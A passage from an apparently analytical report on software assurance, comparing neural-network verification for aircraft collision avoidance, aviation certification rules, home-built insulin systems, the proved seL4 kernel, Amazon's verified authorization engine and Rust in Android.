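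Some current tools can do this for suitable systems. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, handles networks that control moving systems, such as a car that must keep a safe distance. Another approach is to find a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the system. If the number always falls until the system reaches its intended state, the controller is stable. The contest includes a Lyapunov problem, but the network in it has only 275 parameters. Another set of control problems uses networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, still far fewer than an ACAS Xu network has.

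These proofs also depend on a world model. If the model limits other aircraft to turning at most 3 degrees per second, the proof does not cover an aircraft that turns faster. A proof about the original table would have the same limitation.

### Whether the network was harder to assure than the table

For the properties that Reluplex checked, the network was harder to assure than the table. If each score takes four bytes, a two-gigabyte table holds about 500 million scores, and a simple program could read them all in minutes. To check that an intruder directly ahead never produces "clear of conflict", the program would compare the five scores in each relevant entry. Reluplex took 11 hours to prove two versions of this property for the networks.

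The table is not completely transparent, since nobody can understand 500 million numbers by reading them. Real positions also usually fall between entries, so the checker must consider how the software fills the gaps. But it would still be checking a finite list and a simple rule for filling those gaps, rather than hundreds of nodes whose combined effect is hard to predict.

The network fits on modest hardware, which is an advantage for certification. If the full table does not fit, the alternative may be a coarser table that gives worse advice. Katz and his colleagues noted that the network could sometimes outperform the table because its output varies smoothly between the table's points.

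ACAS Xu is also unusually well suited to neural network verification, because the table provides a nearly complete specification. Engineers can compare the network's advice with the table's for any input. A network that recognizes runways in camera images has no such table, and nobody can write a formula that defines exactly which images show a runway.

### How large a network tools can handle

Verification tools have become much faster since 2017. Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours for each successful proof of the first property in the table above. The contest still includes ACAS Xu, with 186 problems and a combined time limit of six hours, or just under two minutes each on average.

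The field is also growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets.

| Problem set in 2026 | Parameters per network |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 |
| Image recognition with vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures | 3.6 million |
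| VGGNet16, an older image recognition network | 138 million |

The largest network that the organizers set as a problem is about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, but tools do not solve every problem. The questions also tend to be narrower for image networks. A typical one is whether tiny changes to a particular picture could alter its label. A proof for 200 pictures does not extend to the next picture the camera takes, whereas the ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of possible encounters.

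The difficulty of a proof depends on the type of network and the range of inputs as well as on the number of parameters. The vision transformers, for example, are far smaller than VGGNet16, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

For larger problems, two verification tools from Vanderbilt University also offer conformal prediction, which uses sample runs to estimate a range that the output will probably stay within. This scales better, but its guarantee is only probabilistic because it rests on statistical evidence.

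### What regulators accept instead

Neither Europe nor the United States has finished its rules for machine learning in aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first proposal in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency still had to respond to public comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In the meantime, the agency handles applications individually, under special conditions based on its guidance papers.

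Industry is writing a separate standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft, gave a publication date of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. The first edition covers only networks that learn from labeled examples before entering service and do not change afterward. It also goes no higher than level C, because the committee could not agree on guidance for levels A and B.

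European regulators initially set the same limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects, starting with low-risk ones. The avionics company Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Pilots can ignore the advice, so the software is only level D. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show that it met the requirements. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, this was a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results.

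The European guidance asks for similar evidence in more detail:

- Developers must document where their data came from and show that it represents the conditions of flight.
- They must measure performance on separate data that played no part in training.
- They must test how the network responds to noise and unusual conditions, and put a numerical limit on how much worse it might perform on new inputs.
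- They must explain its outputs well enough for engineers to investigate faults and for pilots to use the advice.

EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, also stresses monitoring after deployment to detect declining performance or changes in the data.

The numerical limit on a network's error rate on new inputs comes from statistics. Suppose a network makes errors on 2% of *n* independent test cases. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, limits the chance that the test error rate is at least *d* below the true rate to at most e^(−2*nd*²). Being 95% confident that the true rate is below 3% (*d* = 0.01) requires about 15,000 cases. Being equally confident that it is below 2.1% (*d* = 0.001) requires about 1.5 million. Both figures assume that the test cases resemble real flights, which is often the hardest part to establish.

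This helps explain the limit at level C. Aviation guidance generally allows major failures about once in 100,000 hours. By the earlier rule, supporting that rate would take 300,000 hours of failure-free testing, compared with three billion for catastrophic failures. A thousand simulators could complete that testing for major failures in less than two weeks.

Formal methods have only a small role in these rules so far. European regulators are exploring them as one way to show compliance, and EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) video series has an episode on their use in the draft standard. But developers cannot yet use a proof to exceed the level C limit. Collision avoidance would probably rank above level C, so the ACAS Xu networks could be ineligible despite being among the most closely verified neural networks. The limit is stricter than a proof requirement, because even a successful proof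 would not be enough. It may be sensible while proofs cover only single advisories and rounding can undermine them, but it gives developers little reason to improve those proofs.

Bezzecchi and his colleagues, who work for aircraft and avionics manufacturers, warn that conflicting American and European rules could delay technology that would make flying safer. Their concern is reasonable, though they would also benefit from cheaper approval. Displacement is less of a danger in airliners than in most other fields, because the alternatives need certification too. An airline that can't install a neural network can't legally install something unchecked instead. It will usually keep using conventional software that has met DO-178C, though it may miss an improvement.

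## Small-aircraft instruments and home-built insulin systems: what users do when approval is slow

When approval is slow, private pilots and patients have more freedom than airlines, which can't install unapproved equipment. In the United States, an amateur can build an airplane and fit it with instruments that the FAA has never approved. People with diabetes can download free code and use it to control their insulin pumps.

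Regulators in both fields wanted tests, safety analyses and evidence of quality control, but did not require formal proof. These cases can therefore show what people do when approval is slow or expensive, and give some idea of whether those people come to harm, but can't show how long a proof would take or how much safety it would add.

### Newer instruments in amateur-built planes

By 2013 the average small airplane in the United States was 40 years old. In the *Small Airplane Revitalization Act* (2013), Congress blamed regulatory barriers for the lack of new designs and ordered the FAA to rewrite its rules. A committee of manufacturers, trade associations and foreign regulators had also considered detailed design rules a major barrier to adding safety equipment to existing planes, according to the FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category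 Airplanes* (2016). Many committee members would profit from cheaper certification, but the market for cockpit instruments supports their complaint.

An attitude indicator shows whether an airplane is banking, climbing or diving, which a pilot in cloud cannot judge by eye. Many older indicators run on a vacuum system, and electronic ones are less likely to fail, according to FAA research cited in GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency. The owner of a certified plane usually needed an instrument with its own FAA approval, plus a second approval to install it. Amateur builders needed neither. By April 2016, more than 15,000 amateur-built and light-sport aircraft had electronic displays from one company, according to Dynon's *EFIS-D10A Now STC Approved* (2016). (Light-sport aircraft are small, simple planes that follow industry standards.)

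That month the FAA allowed owners of several common Cessna and Piper models to replace their attitude indicators with a Dynon display that lacked the usual equipment approval. AIN's *EAA Gets STC for ASTM'd Dynon EFIS in Certified Aircraft* (2016) called this a first and put the price at under $2,300. Aviation Consumer listed a rival from Sandia at $3,600 before installation, so the Dynon cost at least a third less. Another rival, from L-3, cost $6,000, but L-3 had designed it as a backup for larger displays.

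Years of use in uncertified planes had given the FAA evidence about the Dynon display that it would otherwise have lacked. *Technique*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, predicted that other makers would use the same route. Garmin soon offered its G5 display for certified planes too, after first selling it for amateur-built and light-sport ones, according to Trescott's *Low Cost, Garmin G5 Electronic Flight Instrument*.

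### How the FAA eased approval

The FAA began with angle-of-attack indicators, which show the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. According to Avionics Today's *FAA Alters Angle of Attack for Crash Prevention* (2014), loss of control, mainly through stalls, accounted for nearly 40% of fatal accidents in general aviation (mostly private flying).

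*Approval of Non-Required Angle of Attack (AoA) Indicator Systems* (Hempe and Seipel, 2014) set out the FAA's new procedure. A maker could certify in writing that its indicator met an industry standard, and the FAA could accept that statement without an audit. To qualify, the indicator had to work separately from the plane's certified systems, pose no danger to the plane if it failed, and be labeled as not for use as a primary instrument. Flying's *AoA For The Masses?* pointed out that the procedure did not simplify approval of the installation.

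The FAA's *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016) extended the idea to other optional safety equipment, such as traffic warnings and fire extinguishers. It offered a simple route to approval for equipment whose failure would have only a minor effect. The FAA (2019) reported in its safety magazine that Rosen, which makes sun visors, got its first approval in six weeks, compared with 18 months to two years by the usual route. The head of AeroVonics, which makes a small multifunction display, expected to spend about 90% less on getting a product to market but could not promise that the process would be faster.

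These are large savings, but the FAA had issued only about a dozen approvals by the end of February 2019, some of them for phone chargers and tablet mounts. Autopilots that move the main flight controls did not qualify. An autopilot could prevent far more accidents than a sun visor, but it could also cause one, so the FAA had good reason to ask for more evidence.

The wider reform replaced detailed instructions with required results. According to GAO, for example, the FAA condensed 32 regulations on instrument design and placement into one, which requires clear and conspicuous markings. Manufacturers can follow an industry standard or propose their own way to show compliance. The FAA issued the new rules, known as Part 23, a year after Congress's deadline, and they took effect in August 2017.

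The new rules did not speed up approval right away. By July 2020 the FAA had not finished reviewing any new airplane design under them. Its staff were unsure how much detail to ask for, and some applicants spent a lot of time matching industry standards to the rules. As at Darlington, uncertainty about what evidence would be enough caused delay. The FAA later published guidance, and in March 2025 it told GAO that approval times had fallen.

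The new rules were looser in some respects but stricter about stalls and icing, which the FAA expected to improve safety. It estimated the benefits at $17.9 million from improved safety and $9.9 million from lower costs, against $3.9 million in new costs. Most of the estimated benefit therefore seems to have come from the stricter requirements.

### Whether easier approval reduced accidents

General Aviation News (2013) reported that the FAA's administrator had promised the new rules would double safety at half the cost. Nobody can yet test that promise against accident records. In 2025 the FAA said very few planes approved under the new rules were in service, and it would probably be a long time before it could compare them with older ones.

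The General Aviation Joint Steering Committee's *Angle of Attack Indicator Update* (2017) says that makers introduced four new indicators within months of the 2014 procedure, but the committee still had no count of how many planes carried one. Studies of how pilots fly with the indicators have had mixed results. Researchers at the University of North Dakota found that pilots with indicators lowered the nose about 0.7° more in the final turn before landing, when a badly chosen pitch can lead to a stall. In a separate study, pilots flew steadier approaches in some conditions when they had more information about angle of attack. But in simulated engine failures, results from two universities showed no difference in stability with or without the indicators. At one of the two, pilots who had an indicator but no training in its use flew less stable approaches than the other groups.

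Electronic displays have a mixed record too. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, compared planes built between 2002 and 2006 with and without electronic "glass cockpits". Planes with glass cockpits had fewer accidents overall but a higher rate of fatal ones, at 1.03 per 100,000 flight hours compared with 0.43 for the others, according to Trescott's *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*. This doesn't show that the displays were dangerous, because owners of planes with glass cockpits tend to make longer flights, often in bad weather, as AOPA's *NTSB studies glass cockpits and safety* explains. But it undermines the assumption that getting modern instruments into more planes will quickly save lives.

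Amateur-built planes are riskier than other small planes. They made up nearly 10% of the general aviation fleet but had about 15% of the accidents, according to the NTSB's *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012). Plane & Pilot's *Amateur-Built Safety* gives their accident rate in 2010 as 21.17 per 100,000 hours, compared with 9.49 for other planes. General Aviation News (2012) reported that their fatal accident rate from 2001 to 2011 was more than three times that of comparable aircraft, and that an unusually large share of their accidents came early in a plane's life.

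Suppose a pilot switches from a certified plane with old instruments to an amateur-built one with new instruments. Even if the new instruments prevented every loss-of-control accident, they would cut the risk of a fatal accident by only about 40%. Because the amateur-built plane starts with three times the certified plane's risk, the pilot would still face 1.8 times the original risk. This estimate is rough because amateur builders may fly differently from other pilots. Many also build planes for enjoyment or to save money, so nobody knows how many would have bought certified planes if approval had been cheaper.

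### Insulin systems that patients built

People with type 1 diabetes have to replace the insulin their bodies no longer make. Too little insulin lets their blood glucose rise and can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids, while too much can cause seizures, coma or death. By the early 2010s many patients had a sensor that measured their glucose and a pump that delivered insulin, but they had to work out the doses themselves.

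In 2015 Nate Racklyeft, Pete Schwamb and other volunteers developed Loop, a free iPhone app that connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump. It predicts the user's glucose level from sensor readings, recent insulin and the meals the user enters, then raises or lowers the pump's steady supply of insulin. A small radio device passes commands from the phone to the pump. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) reports that patients began building such systems before any company sold one.

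Some people still chose home-built insulin systems after approved ones arrived. Of 547 new Loop users who answered a question about their earlier treatment, 53 had already used an automated system, including 37 who had used Medtronic's approved 670G. *Initiation of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Artificial Pancreas System Improves Glycemic Control*, a case report from January 2026, says that no commercial system was approved or on sale in China, so patients and hospitals there had to rely on home-built ones.

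Lum and colleagues followed 558 people in the United States, aged 1 to 71, for six months after they started using Loop. CREATE, the first randomized trial of an open-source system, ran at four sites in New Zealand. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* describes its design. Burnside and colleagues, who published the results in 2022, assigned 44 people to an open-source system and 53 to a sensor and pump without automatic dosing. Both studies used a target range of 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per deciliter of blood.

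| | Loop study | CREATE |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 558 | 97 |
| Length | 6 months | 24 weeks |
| Time in target range, automated | 67% before, 73% after | 61% before, 71% after |
| Time in target range, comparison group | None | 58% before, 55% after |
| Severe low glucose | 51 events in 35 people | None in either group |
| Ketoacidosis | None confirmed | None in either group |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, people using CREATE's open-source system spent 14 percentage points more time with their glucose in range than the comparison group, or over three extra hours a day. Because CREATE assigned people to the system at random, it is better evidence of benefit than the Loop study, which tells us more about how people manage without help from trial staff.

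Home-built systems also seem to control glucose about as well as approved ones. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”*, discuss a randomized trial in which 20 people got results similar to those of commercial systems, though they used the home-built one for only four weeks. Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (2026), in *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, reached a similar conclusion from the records of young patients in Canada.

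### Self-selected users and unreported harm

The people who build these systems are unusual. In the Loop study, 70% of those who reported their household income had at least $100,000 a year, and most participants had their diabetes under good control before they started. Home-built systems also show better results in studies of patients who chose them. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* includes a British comparison in which 30 users of home-built systems spent 78.5% of their time in range, compared with 68.2% for 38 users of the Medtronic 670G. *Clinical characteristics, glycemic control & quality of life*, by Ventura, Messias and colleagues (2026), also reports an average of 78.5% for 62 users of a home-built system in Brazil. Both figures are well above the 71% in CREATE, probably in part because skilled and motivated patients are more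 likely to build their own.

The figures on severe low glucose need even more caution. Loop users had 18.7 such events per 100 person-years, compared with 181 in the three months before they joined. This apparent 90% reduction compares events that participants reported from memory with later events that the researchers reviewed individually. Just 29 people accounted for about two-thirds of the earlier events. Some may have joined after an unusually bad few months and would have improved anyway. The rate with Loop was also higher than in trials of other automated systems, although some of those trials excluded people who had recently had a severe low. The researchers attributed only one of the 51 later events to Loop itself.

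Some harm may be missing from the results. The researchers excluded 241 of the 799 people who enrolled, nearly all because they had supplied too little data. Another 62 stopped sending Loop data for unknown reasons. A patient who gave up Loop after a frightening experience in the first week could be in either group.

The study was also too small to rule out rare disasters. It covered about 273 person-years, so if a fault caused one death per 1,000 person-years, the study would have had only about a 24% chance of seeing even one.

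In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients against using unauthorized diabetes devices. It cited one report of a patient who needed medical attention for an insulin overdose after combining an illegally marketed glucose sensor with an unauthorized dosing system. A single report is weak evidence of how often this happens. Manufacturers must report serious injuries to the FDA, but patients who assemble their own systems don't have to.

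JDRF, a diabetes charity, replied that most people with type 1 diabetes were not reaching their glucose goals and already took considerable risks every day. Those risks are the right baseline for people who would otherwise calculate doses by hand, but less so for people who could get an approved automated system.

The patients' experience helped produce an approved version. Tidepool, a nonprofit whose staff took part in the Loop study, planned to use the study's data to support an application for its own version of the app. The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023, about eight years after the volunteers started.

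### Unapproved but open to inspection

When slow approval pushes people toward unapproved systems, those systems are not always harder to inspect. Loop's code is public, so anyone can check how it calculates a dose. Approved products can be less transparent. Under the FAA's new rules, for example, a manufacturer's own method of showing that its plane is safe remains a trade secret. Some FAA staff told GAO that this could make it hard for repair companies to tell whether a modification would undermine the original safety case.

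Open code has not necessarily been checked, though. Participants in the Loop study used several variants of the app, so a careful review of one would not necessarily cover the others. The first pumps that worked with Loop were older Medtronic models. Patients could automate their treatment with these pumps because they accepted unsecured remote commands, which an attacker could also use to order a dose.

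Relatively few people switched to home-built systems, either because they were satisfied with what they had or because building a system was too difficult. Lum and colleagues estimated that Loop had up to 9,000 users worldwide by February 2020, while the FDA says that millions of Americans use glucose monitors and insulin delivery devices.

The earlier displacement calculation was based on the assumption that people are worse off with an unverified system than with nothing new. That seems true of amateur-built planes but false of home-built insulin systems. If the home-built systems are as good as they appeared in the trials, slow approval mainly harmed the patients who waited.

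## Proof and weaker guarantees adopted without a mandate: seL4, Amazon and Android

Patients who built their own insulin systems accepted less evidence than regulators wanted, but other builders have adopted stronger guarantees than anyone required. Researchers in Sydney proved that the code of seL4, an operating-system kernel, meets its full specification. Amazon replaced a heavily used security component with one it had proved correct, and Google now writes much of Android's new code in Rust, a language that rules out most memory errors. Both companies report that these changes also saved time or made their software faster. If they are right, builders sometimes choose the safer method without a rule requiring it, but nearly all the evidence comes from the organizations themselves.

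### A proof of an entire kernel

An operating system's kernel has full control of the hardware, so a fault there can undermine everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which leaves as much as possible to ordinary programs, including file systems and device drivers. It provides basic mechanisms for allocating memory and processor time, passes messages between programs and controls what each can access. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that created it, the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C.

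Like a development in the B method, the proof connects several descriptions of the same system. An abstract specification describes the effect of every request a program can make. A more detailed version, which the team generated from a working prototype, adds the data structures and algorithms. The last description is the C code. The team used a theorem prover to show that each version behaves only as the one above it allows. If the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, always finishes handling a request, and resists any malformed request a program sends. Class A1 of the Orange Book required a proof only about the design, so this result is much stronger.

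Most of the work went into invariants, properties that must stay true whatever the kernel does. For example, if the kernel keeps a list of programs waiting for the processor, with each entry linked to its neighbors, the team must prove that operations on the list keep the links correct and that no other operation in the kernel damages them. seL4 needed more than 150 invariants, many of which depend on one another. Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's creators, reports in the survey *seL4* that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification roughly quadruples the work.

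Student projects and work on a version for another processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest. The proof revealed another 144. Many were simple typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. A professional test team would probably have found more than 16, so these figures are weak evidence of how proof compares with thorough testing.

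### What the proof cost

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, broke down the effort.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Specifications and proofs for seL4 itself | 11.5 |
| Later proofs of security properties | 4.1 |
| Later proof that the machine code matches the C | 2 |

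The first three rows add up to 22.7 person-years, or $362 per line of code. With the tools already built, Klein and his colleagues expected a similar kernel to take 8 person-years, or $127 per line. They compared this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for level 6 of the Common Criteria, which demands less proof. (Their 2009 article gave $10,000, which they later corrected as a typing error.)

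The comparison favors proof, but it is rough. The $127 is a forecast, and a certified product also needs documents and outside evaluators that seL4's figure doesn't include. A standard estimating tool put an ordinary kernel of this size, with no special assurance, at 4 person-years. Compared with that estimate, proof would double the effort needed for a new kernel even if the forecast is right, and the original project took nearly six times the effort.

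Later changes also took time, but they remained possible, unlike at Darlington. Small optimizations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. One change that affected less than 5% of the code took about a person-year, because it broke assumptions used throughout the proof. After every change, a tool rechecks all the proofs and identifies the parts that need more work. The team has kept developing the kernel this way, and by 2026 the proofs had grown to well over a million lines.

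### Flaws in the parts that nobody proved

In 2009 the seL4 team assumed that the compiler, assembly code, startup code, cache management and hardware were correct. It later removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the machine code matches the C code. The proofs still apply only when the kernel runs on a single core, and they don't rule out information leaks through timing.

Some of the remaining assumptions turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), published in July, lists two flaws that affected even verified configurations. On some 32-bit Arm processors, a program with the right permissions could crash the whole system by making the kernel perform cache maintenance on memory no longer in use. This flaw was present in every earlier version. The other flaw let one program's value in a special register leak or change when the kernel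 switched between programs.

Neither flaw contradicts the theorem, since cache maintenance and switching were among the parts the team had assumed to be correct. But a buyer who had heard only that the kernel "can never crash" would have been misled. The next release fixed more problems in unverified configurations and in code the proofs don't cover. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of them. This is a good record for the proved code, and it suggests that an auditor with limited time should start with the trusted base.

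### Attackers inside a drone's computer

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the program began with a team of professional attackers, who had six weeks and full access to the source code of several vehicles. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and took control of a small quadcopter in flight.

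Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a new language that prevents memory errors. They also proved that the new software would discard any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorized sender. The attackers spent another six weeks on the new version and could not break in.

For the next test, the researchers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two compartments, one for the critical software and one for Linux and an unverified camera program. Boeing set up its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots, similarly. This time the attackers started inside the Linux compartment with full administrator rights, as if they had already broken in. After six weeks they had not escaped from it or disrupted either vehicle. They also attacked the quadcopter from inside while it was flying and destroyed the camera program, but the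 flight continued normally. In a separate flight test of the helicopter, the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

The test is strong evidence for the design as a whole, but it can't show how much the proof contributed, because nobody gave the attackers the same vehicles with a well-made but unproved microkernel. The rules excluded physical attacks, the researchers assumed the hardware was correct, and a hostile government could spend far longer than six weeks.

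### Who uses seL4

The electric car maker NIO began selling a model with seL4 in 2024 and has since added it to others. Heiser also lists SureVoice, a system for communication between aircraft and the ground, and unnamed national security systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre started studying the kernel in 2016 and has worked on several products and systems based on it, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). Developers are also adapting it for satellites and a small military robot. Andronick (2024), the foundation's chief executive, announced that Apple had joined the foundation in April 2024, but membership is not evidence that Apple uses seL4 in a product.

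This is a modest list for a free kernel 17 years after its proof. The cost of the proof cannot be the main obstacle, because users don't pay it. Heiser says adoption is limited because seL4 comes with no file system, networking or device drivers, and because designing a good system on top of it takes rare expertise. Most of the successful users worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of the creators' university. DEC's VAX kernel, which lacked Ethernet support, had a similar problem. Newer systems built on seL4, such as LionsOS and Kry10 OS, now supply many of the missing parts.

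Nobody required seL4, but governments paid for much of it. Australia funded the original research, and British, American and German agencies support the current proofs. The case is therefore better evidence that firms will adopt a proved component once it exists than that they will pay to create one.

### Amazon's authorization engine

Amazon did pay for its own proof. Its cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has an authorization engine that decides whether to allow each request to read a file or start a machine by checking rules that customers have written. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues at Amazon, reports that the engine is called a billion times a second. Any change to the engine might lock customers out or let strangers in.

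Over four years, Amazon built a replacement authorization engine in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a program against its specification. According to HCSS's *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization*, the engineers wrote a simple, high-level description of authorization, then an efficient program, and used Dafny to prove properties of the engine.

Suppose the engine should allow a request if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. The obvious program reads every rule before deciding. A faster one reads the forbidding rules first and stops as soon as one applies. An engineer shows that the shortcut is safe by proving that both programs give the same answer for every request and set of rules. If a later programmer forgets that a forbidding rule overrides a permitting one, the proof fails before any customer is affected.

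Amazon used testing as well as proof because each checked something the other could not. The proof could not show that the specification matched what customers already relied on, so Amazon ran the new engine on past requests and compared its decisions with the old engine's. AWS (2024) said in a conference talk that it made quadrillions of comparisons. One quadrillion requests is about 12 days of traffic at a billion per second. Rungta (2024) said the work took months.

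Amazon switched to the new engine in 2024 without incident, and Chakarov and colleagues report that performance tripled. The improvement reported in the conference talk was 65%. If that means running time fell by 65%, the new engine is about 2.9 times as fast, so both figures probably describe the same gain.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from proof. AWS's *An unexpected discovery* says that verified code is often faster than the code it replaces, partly because fixing bugs can also speed up a program and partly because engineers feel safe trying bolder optimizations. This is plausible, but a team that spends four years rewriting an old program will usually make it faster even without proof.

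AWS also says that verified code is easier to update. Marc Brooker, a senior AWS engineer, argues that early work on correctness leads to faster delivery, according to the summary of an interview in Antithesis' *Scaling Correctness*. But his claim is not specifically about proving code. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, his 2025 account with Desai of the company's methods, also covers "semi-formal" methods and gives a central place to TLA+, a language for specifying designs. Checking a design this way takes far less work than proving a finished program. Amazon could justify spending four years on one component because a small saving on each call adds up at a billion calls a second, but few companies have software used that heavily.

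### Rust in Android

Google chose a much weaker guarantee for Android, its phone operating system, and applied it to far more code. A programmer's mistake in C or C++ can make a program read or write outside an array, or use memory it has already released. Attackers can often exploit these errors to take over a device.

Rust prevents most of them automatically. Every piece of data has one owner, and the program frees the data's memory when the owner goes out of use. The compiler rejects any program in which a reference might outlive its data. The compiler often can't determine in advance which array entry a program will read, so it adds a check that stops the program if the entry doesn't exist.

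Rust guarantees much less than full proof does, as the train program from the B example shows. If the loop runs one block too far, C may read whatever lies beyond the array and Rust stops the program, while B exposes the mistake before the program runs. If the program returns a limit beyond an occupied block, Rust accepts the program because the error breaks no rule about memory.

Programmers can also mark code as "unsafe" when they need operations the compiler can't check, such as direct control of hardware. About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked this way, according to *Rust in Android*, Google's report on the switch (Vander Stoep, 2025).

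The figures below come from that report and from accounts of Google's earlier data by ThreatDown and The Hacker News (2025).

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | |
| 2024 | Fewer than 50 | 24% |
| 2025 | | Under 20% |

If the counts and shares cover the same reports, the total number of vulnerabilities also fell, from about 293 in 2019 to at most 208 in 2024, so growth in other kinds of vulnerability can't alone explain the falling share.

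Vander Stoep also compared the work of Google's Android developers in Rust and C++. They undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in code review, though the difference in review time was clear only for the largest changes.

### Other explanations for Android's improvement

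Rust cannot account for the whole decline. Vulnerabilities fell by 62% between 2019 and 2022, when Google was still adding far more C++ than Rust to Android. Part of the decline came from old code getting safer as people found and fixed its faults. Google (2024) describes vulnerabilities as having a half-life. With a half-life of two and a half years, for example, 223 vulnerabilities a year would fall to about 56 in five years if new code added none. Some of the new code was also written in Java and Kotlin, which prevent most memory errors, and Google invested heavily in other defenses.

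Rust's own record is better evidence. Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, which it fixed before release, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines in C and C++. One case is a small sample, but the usual 95% upper limit is just under one vulnerability per million lines, about a thousandth of the C and C++ rate. The Rust code is also newer, so researchers and attackers have had less time to examine it. Even if they have found only a tenth of its flaws, its rate would still be about a hundredth of the C and C++ rate.

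Better engineers could explain some of the difference in rollbacks and review times. Ellims raised the same doubt about SPARK and its programmers. Google's comparison covers only Android platform developers, many of whom write both languages, so a large difference in skill is unlikely. A more serious problem is that nobody assigned the work at random. If teams use Rust for new, cleanly designed components and C++ to patch old, tangled ones, Rust changes will need fewer rollbacks even if the language itself makes no difference. The comparison also leaves out the cost of training developers. Vander Stoep suspects that growing expertise explains much of the improvement in review time between 2023 and 2024, so a company new to Rust would probably start more slowly.

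### Strength against reach

| | seL4 | Amazon's engine | Rust in Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Code meets its full specification | Proved properties of authorization decisions | No memory errors outside unsafe code |
| Code covered | 8,700 lines of C, mostly verified | One component | About 5 million lines |
| Main cost | 20.5 person-years for the first proof | Four years of development | Training and review of unsafe code |
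| Use | Some cars, aircraft communications and security systems | A billion calls a second | Android phones |

At Google's historical rate for C and C++, 5 million lines would contain about 5,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities, while a kernel of 8,700 lines would contain about nine. By this count, Rust has prevented hundreds of times as many of these flaws as the proof of seL4 has. Fully proving 5 million lines would also have been unaffordable. Even at $127 per line, it would have cost $635 million, and much more if effort grows with the square of the specification's size.

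Counting flaws undervalues seL4, however. Its proof also covers errors unrelated to memory, and a single flaw in a kernel can expose everything that runs on it. In the HACMS test, fewer than 10,000 lines of proved code confined an attacker who controlled an entire Linux system. But isolation does not protect whatever shares a compartment with the attacker, as the loss of the camera program showed. On a phone, a messaging app may hold the very data an attacker wants, so the attacker may not need to break out of the app.

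For ordinary connected software, the cheaper guarantee has therefore probably prevented more harm. Full proof makes more sense for a small component that protects something critical from attackers, or one that has enough users to share the cost. Builders can also combine the two, as one satellite software platform does by running Rust programs on top of seL4.

Under a rule that recognized only full proof, Google's use of Rust would not have counted. Without any rule, though, some products may never get more than a partial guarantee. Fisher and colleagues expect full proof to remain too expensive for some industries unless regulators, insurers or the threat of lawsuits force companies to use it. The organizers of a panel at the 2026 seL4 conference described a deadlock in which nobody invests in better tools without a market, the market does not grow without a mandate, and regulators won't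 mandate immature tools.

The European Union may instead be moving toward giving makers credit for formal proofs. According to Andronick, who also works for the verification company Proofcraft, a draft EU security standard for operating systems originally ignored formal verification, so a maker with a proved system would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors. The drafters have since accepted three proposals from Andronick to list proofs of correctness, integrity and confidentiality as ways of reducing security risks.

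## Self-driving cars: formal safety rules, road statistics and the cost of waiting

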